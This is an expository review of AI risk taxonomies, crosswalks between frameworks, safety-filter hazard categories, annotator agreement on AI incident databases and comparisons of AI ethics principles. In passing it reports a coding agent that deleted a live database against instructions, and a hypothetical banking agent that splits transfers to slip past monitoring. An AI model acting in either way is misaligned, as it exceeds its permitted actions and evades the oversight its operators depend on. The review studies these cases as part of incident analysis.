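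A record like this can include misinformation, unreliability and overreliance as parts of one chain, so nobody has to choose between them. Software could also search a collection of such records for every system that might harm someone other than its user, which would be hard to do with a list of category names.

Golpayegani and colleagues separated consequence from impact because official definitions of risk differ. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses mainly on health, safety and fundamental rights. The ISO's vocabulary for risk management defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good. A law firm's lost business is a risk in the ISO sense, while the AI Act focuses more on what happens to the client. To cover both in AIRO, Golpayegani and colleagues wrote a third definition of "risk".

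People who use the same ontology can still describe a risk in different words. In one worked example, an exam-monitoring system may be less accurate for students with darker skin. Golpayegani and colleagues gave that risk their own name instead of using one from VAIR. Another company could call the same problem "facial recognition bias", and software would then recognise the match only if both had also linked their terms to the same general concept.

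Crosswalks link existing taxonomies without requiring a common vocabulary. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), of the AI auditing company Eticas, give a detailed crosswalk from the company's taxonomy to 18 other frameworks. They trace one risk, the leaking of personal data, through seven of those frameworks. They call the match exact for four, including the MIT repository and IBM's Atlas. They call it close for two, including NIST's guidance on generative AI, and narrow for the EU's AI Act, whose relevant provision concerns attacks on confidentiality.

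Grading the matches is a clear improvement on calling them all "related", but some of the grades look generous. MIT's subdomain covers systems that infer private facts about people as well as systems that leak data, while the three mechanisms that Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe for their risk are all kinds of leak. A company that tested thoroughly for leaks would cover only part of what MIT lists, even though the match is graded exact. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that a single mapping provides evidence for all seven frameworks "at the conceptual level", which doesn't mean a regulator would accept one test as proof of compliance with the others. NIST includes a similar warning with its own collection of crosswalks.

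Crosswalks also need upkeep. In the latest version of their taxonomy, Galdon Clavell and colleagues widened their category from personal data to all sensitive information and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". They kept the old identifier as a redirect, so old references still work. But matches that were exact for the old category may no longer be exact, so someone has to check each match again.

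IBM has combined these approaches by adding tools that connect the Atlas to other taxonomies through an ontology. The tools store the matches in files that users can extend. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, IBM reused parts of AIRO for this. Companies can also add their own risks, which lets them keep their existing terms and map them to the Atlas.

### What governments and companies list

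*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (AIR 2024), by Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of official and commercial lists of AI risks. It draws risks from European, American and Chinese government rules and from the policies of 16 companies, and sorts them into four levels. The top level has four broad categories: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. These divide into 16 narrower categories, then 45 narrower still, and finally 314 specific risks. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) summarises the paper in a review of risk taxonomies.

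According to François and colleagues, companies prioritized operational risks, content safety and compliance. Governments' lists reflected national priorities, which led them to regulate differently. These differences are easy to miss in the top-level categories. A company that bans its users from making weapons and a government that restricts political content could both list their policies under "content safety", although neither had addressed the other's concern.

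Counting the categories that every source shares can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the 16 companies largely agreed, so that each company's policy had an 80% chance of mentioning any given risk, independently of the others. The chance that all 16 would mention it is

$$0.8^{16} \approx 0.028$$

Only about nine of the 314 risks would then appear in every policy. Real policies aren't independent, since lawyers copy from one another and companies follow the same laws, so the true overlap could well be larger. But a short list of shared categories would not by itself show that companies disagreed. It would help more to know how many categories any two policies share, and whether a company left something out because it permits it, another rule covers it, or nobody thought of it.

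Joining taxonomies does not fill gaps that they all share, and these gaps can matter more than differences in names. François and colleagues, who met with more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco in 2024, think existing taxonomies probably over-represent the views of system developers. They compare AI with cars, where a safety standard might protect only the driver, or also children in the back seat, or also pedestrians. Many lists of AI risks similarly cover users more fully than people affected by a system's decisions, such as someone denied a benefit by an algorithm.

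### Hazard categories in working software

Safety filters check what people ask an AI system and what it answers. They are a more practical test of taxonomies because a developer has to give the filters definite categories. The industry consortium MLCommons uses a list of hazards in its AILuminate safety benchmark. François and colleagues call the list a common example and name nine of its categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, specialised advice, and defamation.

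All nine MLCommons hazards appear under nearly the same names in Llama Guard 3, Meta's family of filters, which also covers privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and elections. The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is the best sign of the MLCommons list's practical influence. A developer could test a model against the hazards and then filter it with nearly the same categories.

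Other filters use different categories. The table shows where the invented precedent would most naturally fit in seven of the filters that François and colleagues compared, judging only by category names.

| Filter | Nearest category |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Specialised advice |
| ShieldGemma | None |
| WildGuard | False or misleading information |
| Aegis | Political campaigning and misinformation |
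| MD-Judge | Misinformation harms |
| Beaver-Dam-7B | Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety |
| HarmBench classifier | Misinformation and disinformation |

Most taxonomies have some category for false information, but a filter meant to catch political propaganda might not recognise a fake court case. Llama Guard's "specialised advice" category sounds closest to the lawyer's situation, though the problem was that the chatbot made up a case, not that it discussed law. NVIDIA's Aegis is a version of Llama Guard but has its own list of categories.

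These differences create extra work for developers. François and colleagues report that without a standard taxonomy, combining datasets requires relabeling them, which can be expensive. They also suggest that a developer could use a small Llama Guard model in a live product and the largest ShieldGemma, which is slower, to check data beforehand. But ShieldGemma covers only sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A developer who used both couldn't compare their results on defamation or privacy, and would need a crosswalk between the two taxonomies to compare the rest.

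A common list of hazards also makes some comparisons between models more useful. Two chatbots might each give unsafe answers to 2% of the questions on the same test. Sorting those questions into shared categories might show that one chatbot fails mainly on hate and the other on self-harm, which would matter to a school choosing between them. For the comparison to be fair, evaluators also need a consistent way to decide which answers are unsafe.

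An early version of the MLCommons benchmark used Llama Guard to judge models' answers. Sharing categories made the comparison easier, but it would be less independent if a developer also used Llama Guard to filter its model's answers. The filter and the judge would tend to miss the same things, so the model could look safer than it was. In 2025, François and colleagues still described safety testing as lacking standardisation because there were so many overlapping benchmarks.

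Lists of unsafe content may also become less useful as AI systems take actions as well as write text. François and colleagues describe a banking agent that could check balances, prepare payments and schedule transfers. It could split a large transfer into several of $9,999 and send them at three in the morning, when monitoring is lowest. None of these steps would match a category of unsafe text, so François and colleagues want a taxonomy of actions, with the risks and safeguards for each. Developers would then have to join that taxonomy to the lists they already use.

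### Citations and users

Golpayegani and colleagues took the unusual step of checking how people had used their work. Of the 63 publications that cited their paper on AIRO, only 22 reused the ontology itself. For VAIR, it was eight of 58. Most of the others mentioned the work as background or related work. Even these counts somewhat overstate reuse, because they include authors who had only consulted the concepts as a list.

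People more often used a different part of the VAIR paper, a procedure for deciding whether the AI Act counts a system as high-risk, based on its domain, purpose, capability, user and the people it affects. Fourteen publications reused the paper's legal analysis, mostly this procedure. This fits Star and Griesemer's view that shared methods can matter more than shared meanings, but it isn't strong evidence, since several of the fourteen came from one group at Nokia Bell Labs.

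A volunteer group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) added concepts from AIRO and VAIR to its Data Privacy Vocabulary, which includes the ontology by Golpayegani and Pandit. The concepts now have a group to maintain them, though the result is not an official W3C standard. By July 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues had found only two studies that reused AIRO through the vocabulary.

Bagehorn et al. say that many of IBM's business customers have used the Atlas to think through the risks of their AI systems, often as the start of a conversation. This probably helps those customers, but Bagehorn et al. give no figures and no examples of a customer making a different decision because of it. The repository's count of 74 frameworks has become a standard way to show how fragmented the field is. Golpayegani et al. and Galdon Clavell et al. both cite it while presenting their own taxonomies.

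Better coordination would mean, for example, that two auditors examining the same system reached findings a regulator could compare. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show that auditors would have to agree on much besides the name of a risk. They took published results for a GPT-4 model from March 2023, in which researchers gave the model someone's email address and tested whether it would reveal it. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when the prompt included no examples of such a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. On Eticas's scale of 0 to 5, these results score 1, 4 and 5. Eticas bases the overall grade on the highest score, so the model gets an E, the worst grade. An auditor who averaged the three rates would get 45%, and could give the same model a better grade.

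The thresholds matter just as much. A leak rate has to reach 60% to score 5 if a user entered the data, but only 30% if the model memorised the data in training, because the people concerned may not know that the model has it. The 51% result would have scored 5 instead of 4 if it had involved memorised data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these thresholds a first attempt and publish them only for their worked example, keeping the rest as part of the company's own method. They have also released their broad categories and 32 of their 70 subcategories of risk. Another firm can therefore adopt Eticas's names for those risks, but will have to set the unpublished thresholds itself.

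## Agreement studies: do people sort the same AI harm in the same way?

People who use the same taxonomy may still put the same event in different categories. Researchers can check this by having several people classify the same cases, and a few have done so with AI incidents.

Researchers first write a codebook that defines the categories and gives rules for choosing between them. Two or more annotators then label the same cases without seeing each other's labels. The researchers calculate agreement before the annotators compare answers, because discussion usually settles disagreements. Ideally, the annotators do not help write the codebook, since its writers remember what they meant even where they didn't write it down.

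Besides Cohen's kappa, these studies use two other measures. Krippendorff's alpha compares the annotators' actual disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$, and works for any number of annotators even if some labels are missing:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 0.7 therefore means that the annotators disagreed 30% as much as they would have by chance.

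The Jaccard index suits cases that can have several labels. It divides the number of labels both annotators chose by the number that at least one chose. Suppose one annotator files the chatbot's invented legal precedent under misinformation, financial loss and reputational harm, and another files it under misinformation, financial loss and loss of rights. They share two labels out of four, so the index is 0.5. The index doesn't correct for chance. If a form offered only five labels and each annotator ticked four, they would score at least 0.6 even if they ticked at random.

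### The AI Incident Database and its taxonomies

The AI Incident Database is one of the best-known public collections of AI failures. Its editors turn news stories, legal allegations and other public reports into entries, hoping that developers will avoid repeating the failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulties of running it. The database held more than 750 incidents when that paper was written, and 1,460 by the time of *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

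The editors accept any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. One entry is about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own monitor, which defines an incident as an event that led to harm and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Running a red light without hitting anyone would probably be a hazard under these definitions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, uses another definition, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that each of the three collections also has its own taxonomy of harm.

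Annotators also have to agree on what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has a single entry for the scandal, but annotators could reasonably count each family as a separate incident.

Researchers have applied two main taxonomies to the database. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed one to describe harm. Annotators record whether the harm was tangible (an observable injury, loss or damage) or intangible (often dependent on social norms or culture). They also distinguish harm that happened from near misses and from harm that might happen later.

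*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the other taxonomy, called Goals, Methods and Failures. Annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and which technical fault led to the harm. They can usually read the goal straight from a news story, but often have to infer the fault from their own expertise. They mark each label as "known" or "potential", and in the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". They also save the passage that supports each label and explain their reasoning, so readers can check the labels.

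Before choosing a fault, annotators look up earlier incidents in which the system had the same goal. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes the annotators less independent.

By 2024, annotators had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 incidents and the other taxonomy to 188. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet applied any taxonomy to the whole database. The database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

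Paeth and colleagues' experience supports that assumption. CSET's team repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions about the setting of each incident to focus annotators on the essential details. Paeth and colleagues write that with these steps variation between annotators can be "reduced but not removed", partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task. They don't give agreement figures, so we can't tell how much the revisions helped.

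Annotators had particular trouble with intangible harm, because they often couldn't tell whether it had happened or only might have. According to one entry, YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. An annotator who thinks polarisation harms society would record a harm, but one who looks for an injured individual might not, even after reading the same reports and definition.

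### A small test with security incidents

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, published agreement figures for a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. They asked experts what a report of such an attack should contain and made a form based on the answers. Two of the authors used the form on 16 incidents and reworded several questions. Three authors then used the revised form on five incidents. Their agreement on each incident, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. If two people give an incident the same number of labels, an index of 0.71 means that about five in every six of each person's labels match the other's.

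That is encouraging for such an open-ended form, but the coders had helped to write it and coded only five incidents. They disagreed most about how to classify harm. Two of the three knew much less about that subject than the third, which Bieringer and colleagues take as a sign that coders need guidelines. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which there is no standard method for assessing.

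Under the taxonomy's definition, an event is an AI security incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Two people who disagree about whether an attack caused such a harm would therefore also disagree about whether to record it as an incident.

ChatGPT agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other, with an agreement index of about 0.55. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human annotators. The OECD's monitor uses language models to decide whether an event is an incident, a hazard or neither. That is simpler than filling in the whole form, and newer models may do better, so we can't infer the monitor's accuracy from the 0.55. The monitor would still be worth testing, since many researchers take their cases from it.

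In late 2025, the European standards body ETSI chose the taxonomy as the basis for a reporting standard. By then, experts had given the taxonomy favourable feedback, but this small study was the only test of whether people apply it in the same way.

### Using disagreement to improve definitions

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, used alpha to find faults in their taxonomy while still writing it. They belonged to a group of more than 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, who wanted categories the public could understand. The finished taxonomy has nine types of harm, such as "psychological" and "reputational", divided into 69 narrower categories.

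The volunteers labelled incidents from the AIAAIC Repository using a tool that showed them the definitions as they chose. The tool calculated alpha for each incident and drew a diagram of everyone's answers. The group used low alphas to find definitions that people were reading differently, then discussed and revised them before the next round. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, the volunteers made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents.

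This seems a sensible way to write a taxonomy, because it replaces general complaints about vagueness with specific incidents that a definition didn't settle. Abercrombie and colleagues hope average alpha will rise as they continue, but expect it never to reach 1, because annotators always vary a little and new uses of AI will keep producing cases the definitions weren't written for.

But a rising alpha would be hard to interpret, because the definitions might be getting clearer or the volunteers might be learning from their discussions what the group means by each term. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students similarly became very good at understanding each other's names for tangram figures, while people who overheard similar conversations made more mistakes. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't yet tested the taxonomy on anyone outside the group.

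### A larger test with incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection among these studies, with 1,331 public reports of AI incidents in which a child experienced or risked harm. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor. After a pilot, two team members labelled the incidents independently, and the team calculated agreement on a random 150 before the two discussed their answers.

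Alpha was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes (how the technology or the people around it went wrong). By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional. Annotators also flagged incidents for which they had to assume a plausible worst case because the reports didn't confirm the harm. Cohen's kappa for these flags was 0.58.

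An incident at a Baltimore-area school illustrates why people disagree. The school's weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Annotators had to choose one harm to the individual, one harm to society and one main failure. The last column of the table lists other choices from the same codebook that seem reasonable.

| Decision | Code the team chose | Another reasonable code |
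|---|---|---|
| Harm to the student | Loss of rights and freedoms | Emotional distress |
| Harm to society | Erosion of due process | Harm to public safety |
| Main failure | Unreliable system | Inadequate oversight |

Annotators could agree on everything that happened at the school and still choose different codes, because the form allows only one code per question. If they could select several, they would probably disagree less about which codes apply, but might disagree more about how many to select.

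The annotators had the most trouble separating violations of social norms from violations of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Violating norms was the main failure in 398 incidents, breaking rules in 227 and malicious use in 228, so at least 64% of the incidents fall in a category that the annotators found hard to tell apart from another. The finding that violating norms was the most common failure may therefore depend partly on how the annotators settled their disagreements.

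The broader groupings are probably more reliable, because annotators who confused two categories within a group would not change its total. Jiao and colleagues put violations of norms and of rules in the same group, which covers failures in how people deploy and oversee AI. Improper and malicious use also share a group. The paper's main conclusion, that deployment failures (779 incidents) far outnumber technical failures of the model (196), is therefore more reliable than its claims about individual failure modes. But its policy recommendations often cite the individual counts.

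### One annotator and a perfect score

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted failures of AI systems into six classes and asked an engineer at Meta to label 20 of the failures. The engineer saw the class definitions and incident descriptions, but not Bajaj's labels. Bajaj reports that they agreed on all 20, a kappa of 1.00, and calls this strong evidence that experts can apply the classes consistently.

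The procedure was better than having the authors check one another, but agreement between two people is weak evidence about experts in general. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a paper on the same subject, which Bajaj cites, so the two may have shared assumptions. A lawyer or a hospital manager might have read the definitions differently. Adding more incidents wouldn't help, because the study would still measure only how well two people agree.

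The small sample matters less, but a pair who agreed on 86% of cases in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of matching on all 20. The sample also left out the class for operational failures, because Bajaj had no suitable public examples of it.

The ambiguous cases are a better reason for doubt. Two of them involved false legal advice or citations, including a case very like the invented precedent, in which a New York attorney submitted fictitious cases that ChatGPT had generated. Both annotators classed these by their consequence, legal liability, although they could have classed them by their cause, the model's behaviour. For an error by a Waymo self-driving car, both chose the cause, a gap in the company's testing. They may both have switched from consequence to cause because the definitions required it, because they think alike, or because the case descriptions emphasised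 different things. A test with several unconnected annotators, using descriptions that someone else had written, would help separate these explanations.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, and so might have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. For this reason, the paper does not report an agreement figure.

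They instead flagged 113 records in which people could reasonably disagree about who had acted, for example whether the AI system did something itself or a person followed its advice. Real harm occurred in 33% of the records they had classified as actions by an agent. That share fell to 27% when they settled every debatable record in the direction that lowered it, and rose to 42% when they settled them all the other way. This range is more useful than a kappa for judging how far disagreement over labels could change the result.

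### Which labels people apply alike, and whether training helps

Annotators seem to find it easiest to label what a report states outright, such as a system's purpose. They seem to find harm harder to classify, and causes, intentions and what might have happened harder still. This ranking is rough, because the studies used different statistics and different incidents, but it explains why Bieringer and colleagues' coders did worst on harm while Jiao and colleagues' annotators did better on harm than on failures. The security form also had fields for plain facts, such as the model version, which are easier to record than harm.

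None of these studies trained some annotators and not others, or compared how new annotators classified the same incidents under the old and new wording. The evidence that training or rewording helps is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from the editors' experience with CSET's taxonomy and from the coders who knew little about harm. Both make it plausible that guidance removes some disagreement, but we don't know how much.

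Clearer wording should help most when annotators know the facts but lack a rule for choosing a category. Jiao and colleagues told their annotators to record the failure most directly involved in the harm, which gives those who see several failures a starting point for choosing. But outsiders often don't know how a system worked or how many people it affected, and even its developer may not have kept the necessary logs. When facts are missing, better incident reports would help more than better definitions.

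Some disagreement reflects different values. If a codebook had a rule that political polarisation counts as a harm, annotators who followed it would agree more often about the YouTube entry. But they would still understand "harm" differently, and would probably disagree again over the next case the codebook didn't cover.

Broader categories can also raise agreement. If Jiao and colleagues had combined violations of norms with violations of rules, their annotators would have agreed more often, but a regulator could not have used the labels to find companies that had broken the law. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a taxonomy can cover every incident without overlapping categories and still be specific enough to be informative.

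### Agreement and usefulness

A label can be consistent and specific without helping anyone prevent the next incident. If every annotator agreed that the school's weapons detector was unreliable, a school acting on that label might buy a more accurate one. But Jiao and colleagues consider the model's mistake ordinary and think it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. Requiring that confirmation would be the most useful change, and it would also protect students when the more accurate detector made mistakes.

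Researchers could test whether the labels are useful by giving them to people who run AI systems and asking what they would change. If they chose unsuitable remedies, or the same remedy whatever the label, the labels would be of little use even if alpha were high.

A label can also be useful before anyone has measured agreement on it. Kumar and colleagues label failures that happened without an attacker, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. They found 92 such records. They also found that an attacker triggers the failure in every one of the 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test set for AI agents. A developer who relied on InjecAgent would learn from this comparison to add tests without an attacker.

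## Comparisons of ethical documents: the same principles, read differently

Ethical principles raise much the same difficulty as incident labels. A reader can file two organisations' promises of fairness under one heading, even though the organisations would decide a hard case differently. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published at least 200 sets of principles and guidelines for AI, and several research teams have compared them.

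### Three widely endorsed frameworks

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term issues. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of participants supported it, so the list leaves out anything that a sizeable minority opposed. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) reports that several thousand AI researchers and others signed the principles.

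In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the OECD's five principles, following preparatory work by a group of more than 50 experts. The G20 endorsed principles drawn from them a month later, adding the support of China and Russia. The OECD revised the text in 2024, partly because of generative AI. It added a reference to misinformation and called for ways to override, repair or shut down systems that behave dangerously.

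UNESCO's recommendation has the widest endorsement. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft, government representatives negotiated the wording, and all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The United States wasn't a member at the time and rejoined in 2023.

All three were widely adopted, but none is legally binding, so a government or researcher could endorse them without giving up much.

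### What the content analyses counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which appeared after 2016. They accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek that came from an institution and expressed a moral preference for a course of action, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). They coded the texts by hand and grouped the codes into 11 principles, five of which appeared in more than half of the documents.

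| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the codes it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |

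The convergence depends partly on how wide these categories are. One document might recommend a right to appeal automated decisions and another might recommend more varied training data, and both would count as supporting justice and fairness.

Jobin and colleagues spent most of their paper on the differences between the documents. They found that issuers disagreed about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. On transparency, for example, the main supporters of audits were data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while the main supporters of technical solutions were companies. Companies also referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. Among issuers who wanted AI to do good, some meant good for customers, others for "everyone" or for all sentient creatures.

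The 84 documents also weren't all independent, since the list includes three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, two versions of one document from the engineers' association IEEE, and two documents each from IBM, Intel and Microsoft. More broadly, Whittlestone and colleagues can't tell whether the overlap between sets of principles shows a deep consensus that many groups reached separately or a shallow one among people who had read the same papers.

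The United States and Britain together issued 34 of the documents. No African or South American country issued any, though some may have contributed through international organisations. None came from a Chinese issuer either. The choice of search languages may be part of the reason, because a search that excludes Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese will miss untranslated documents in those languages.

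Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard, began a similar study out of frustration. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of principles every other day. She noticed recurring vocabulary but wondered how similar it really was. Her team chose 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into 47 principles under eight themes. All 36 addressed fairness and non-discrimination, compared with 81% of Jobin and colleagues' documents. The difference is unsurprising, since Fjeld's team selected for prominence and Jobin and colleagues tried to collect everything they could find.

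Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published the largest of these studies in 2023. It identified 17 principles across 200 documents, with transparency again the most common. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) cites its finding that publication of such guidelines peaked around 2018, and adds that interest then fell sharply, partly because of saturation and partly because many AI ethicists had come to think that high-level principles were insufficient at best.

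The three teams thus sorted similar material into 11, eight and 17 headings. Their rankings also differ. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a smaller comparison, found privacy and fairness in 17 guidelines each and transparency in 15. I trust the broad finding that the same few words keep appearing, but I put little weight on their ranking.

### Transparency in three documents

Whittlestone and colleagues mention algorithms that can diagnose some conditions more accurately than doctors but can't fully explain their conclusions. If a hospital wanted to use one, its lawyers could consult the Asilomar principles, the OECD principles, or a 2018 report by the House of Lords committee on AI, all of which call for some form of transparency.

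| Source | What it asks for | Could the hospital use the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why | Yes, if investigators could work out what went wrong afterwards |
| House of Lords committee, 2018 | A system that substantially affects someone's life must be able to explain its decisions fully | No |
| OECD, 2019 | People should get meaningful information suited to the context, and be able to challenge results that harm them | Probably, if patients know about it and can learn the main factors behind a diagnosis |

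A content analysis would correctly count all three under transparency, since each calls for some kind of explanation. But a hospital could do what the OECD asks and still be doing something the Lords committee called unacceptable.

*From What to How* (2019) found similar variation when it compared several sets of principles. The EU's expert group asked for "explicability", the OECD asked for "transparency and explainability", and the Beijing AI Principles included transparency in a general instruction to be ethical. *From What to How* describes an emerging consensus but calls it fragile, because slightly different terms make it hard to guarantee that everyone means the same thing.

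Using the same term wouldn't guarantee agreement either. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate system would approve exactly those people. A regulator who thinks fairness means treating equally reliable borrowers equally would be satisfied, but one who thinks it means equal approval rates would object to 60% and 40%. To approve 50 from each group, the bank would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who wouldn't.

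If the regulators stopped using the word "fair", as Chalmers's method requires, they would still disagree about whom the bank should lend to, and no glossary could settle that disagreement. The second regulator might argue that the difference in repayment comes from past discrimination, which the bank shouldn't perpetuate.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many AI principles resemble the four that dominate medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that these principles have influenced medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

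Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers owe their main duty to shareholders, and the people their systems affect may not be customers. For example, a defendant whose sentence depends partly on an algorithm didn't choose the company that supplied it.

Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to more specific rules. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research with human subjects followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared tradition.

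The third difference is that medicine has tested ways of turning principles into decisions. Clinicians mostly follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional bodies have worked out over time, and rarely reason directly from "justice" or "autonomy".

Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. The ACM can expel a programmer who breaks its code of ethics, but in most countries the programmer can carry on working.

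Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on a principle doesn't justify the rules people derive from it. Even if everyone accepts that lending should be fair, somebody still has to justify requiring equal approval rates rather than following some other rule. He expects different sectors to derive conflicting rules from the same principles, and warns against mistaking a compromise over wording for a consensus.

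His second argument seems right, and the bank is an example of it. The comparison with medicine is harder to assess, because medicine has all four supports and we can't tell which matter most. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis, which is better evidence than the small experiment on the ACM code. It found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. This suggests that penalties and management are the supports worth building first.

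Some of his argument has also dated. He wrote that a principled approach could count as successful if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. The EU's AI Act has since given developers legal duties, though it doesn't oblige them to put users' interests first, as doctors must with patients. His proposal to license developers of high-risk systems would go further.

### Working from the conflicts between principles

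Whittlestone and colleagues also think principles are too general to guide action, but they suggest a different next step. They want researchers and policymakers to look for tensions, meaning conflicts in which people seem to have to give up some of one important value to get more of another. They name four as especially important:

- better services from personal data, against privacy and autonomy
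- more accurate decisions, against fair and equal treatment
- more personalised services, against solidarity and citizenship
- more convenience from automation, against self-fulfilment and dignity.

In one of their examples, Google DeepMind and London's Royal Free Hospital used patient records to detect acute kidney injury earlier. Under their approach, the hospital would first ask whether the conflict with privacy is a strict trade-off or a practical limitation. If the system could work with fewer records, or with records that never left the hospital, engineers might remove much of the conflict. The hospital could then wait for better methods, or accept some loss of privacy in the meantime.

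If the trade-off is strict, somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for earlier treatment. Whittlestone and colleagues consider this a political decision that needs wide public involvement. They don't think a cost–benefit calculation is enough, because its numbers can depend on unstated judgements about what matters. Decisions in several such cases could then inform a standard for other hospitals.

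This approach helps people coordinate even when they don't reach the same answer. A regulator learns very little when two hospitals both say they "respect privacy". If one says it shared five years of records to detect kidney injury a day earlier and the other says it refused to, the regulator can see where they differ.

But the approach doesn't say how much weight to give each value. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) draws on medical ethics for six conditions that any trade-off should meet. In the medical version, these include having no morally preferable alternative and infringing the losing principle as little as possible. The conditions rule out careless trade-offs, but different developers may still resolve the same conflict differently. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, describes conflicting principles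 as a conundrum for practitioners seven years after Whittlestone and colleagues made their proposal.

### A defence of vague principles

A precise principle can end a negotiation by driving away the people who reject it. Whittlestone and colleagues praise companies' promises not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, because they are specific enough for others to hold the companies to account. But Whittlestone and colleagues acknowledge that this principle applies to only one sector and that many people disagree with it.

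If the OECD had defined fairness as equal approval rates in 2019, some of the 42 countries would probably have refused to sign. Leaving the word undefined kept them in a process that could revise the text five years later. Endorsing "fairness" also obliges a country to answer critics who say its systems are unfair, which it could ignore if it had endorsed nothing. Mittelstadt concedes part of this defence of ambiguity, accepting that at best it lets people adapt a requirement to its context.

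*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors check a product against the company's declared principles before release, and treat failure to meet them as a risk to analyse. This could make vague principles more precise. For example, an auditor at a bank that had committed to fairness would have to ask what result would count as unfair. The bank could choose a convenient answer, but the answer would be written down.

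The defence works only if the negotiation continues. Stix and Maas's worry about vague agreements applies here, and Whittlestone and colleagues warn that principles may just postpone the debate. Mittelstadt adds that companies' promises give policymakers a reason not to regulate. The EU is the best counterexample. Its expert group published broad ethical guidelines in 2019, and the preamble to the AI Act cites them. The EU might have legislated without the guidelines, but they evidently didn't prevent legislation.

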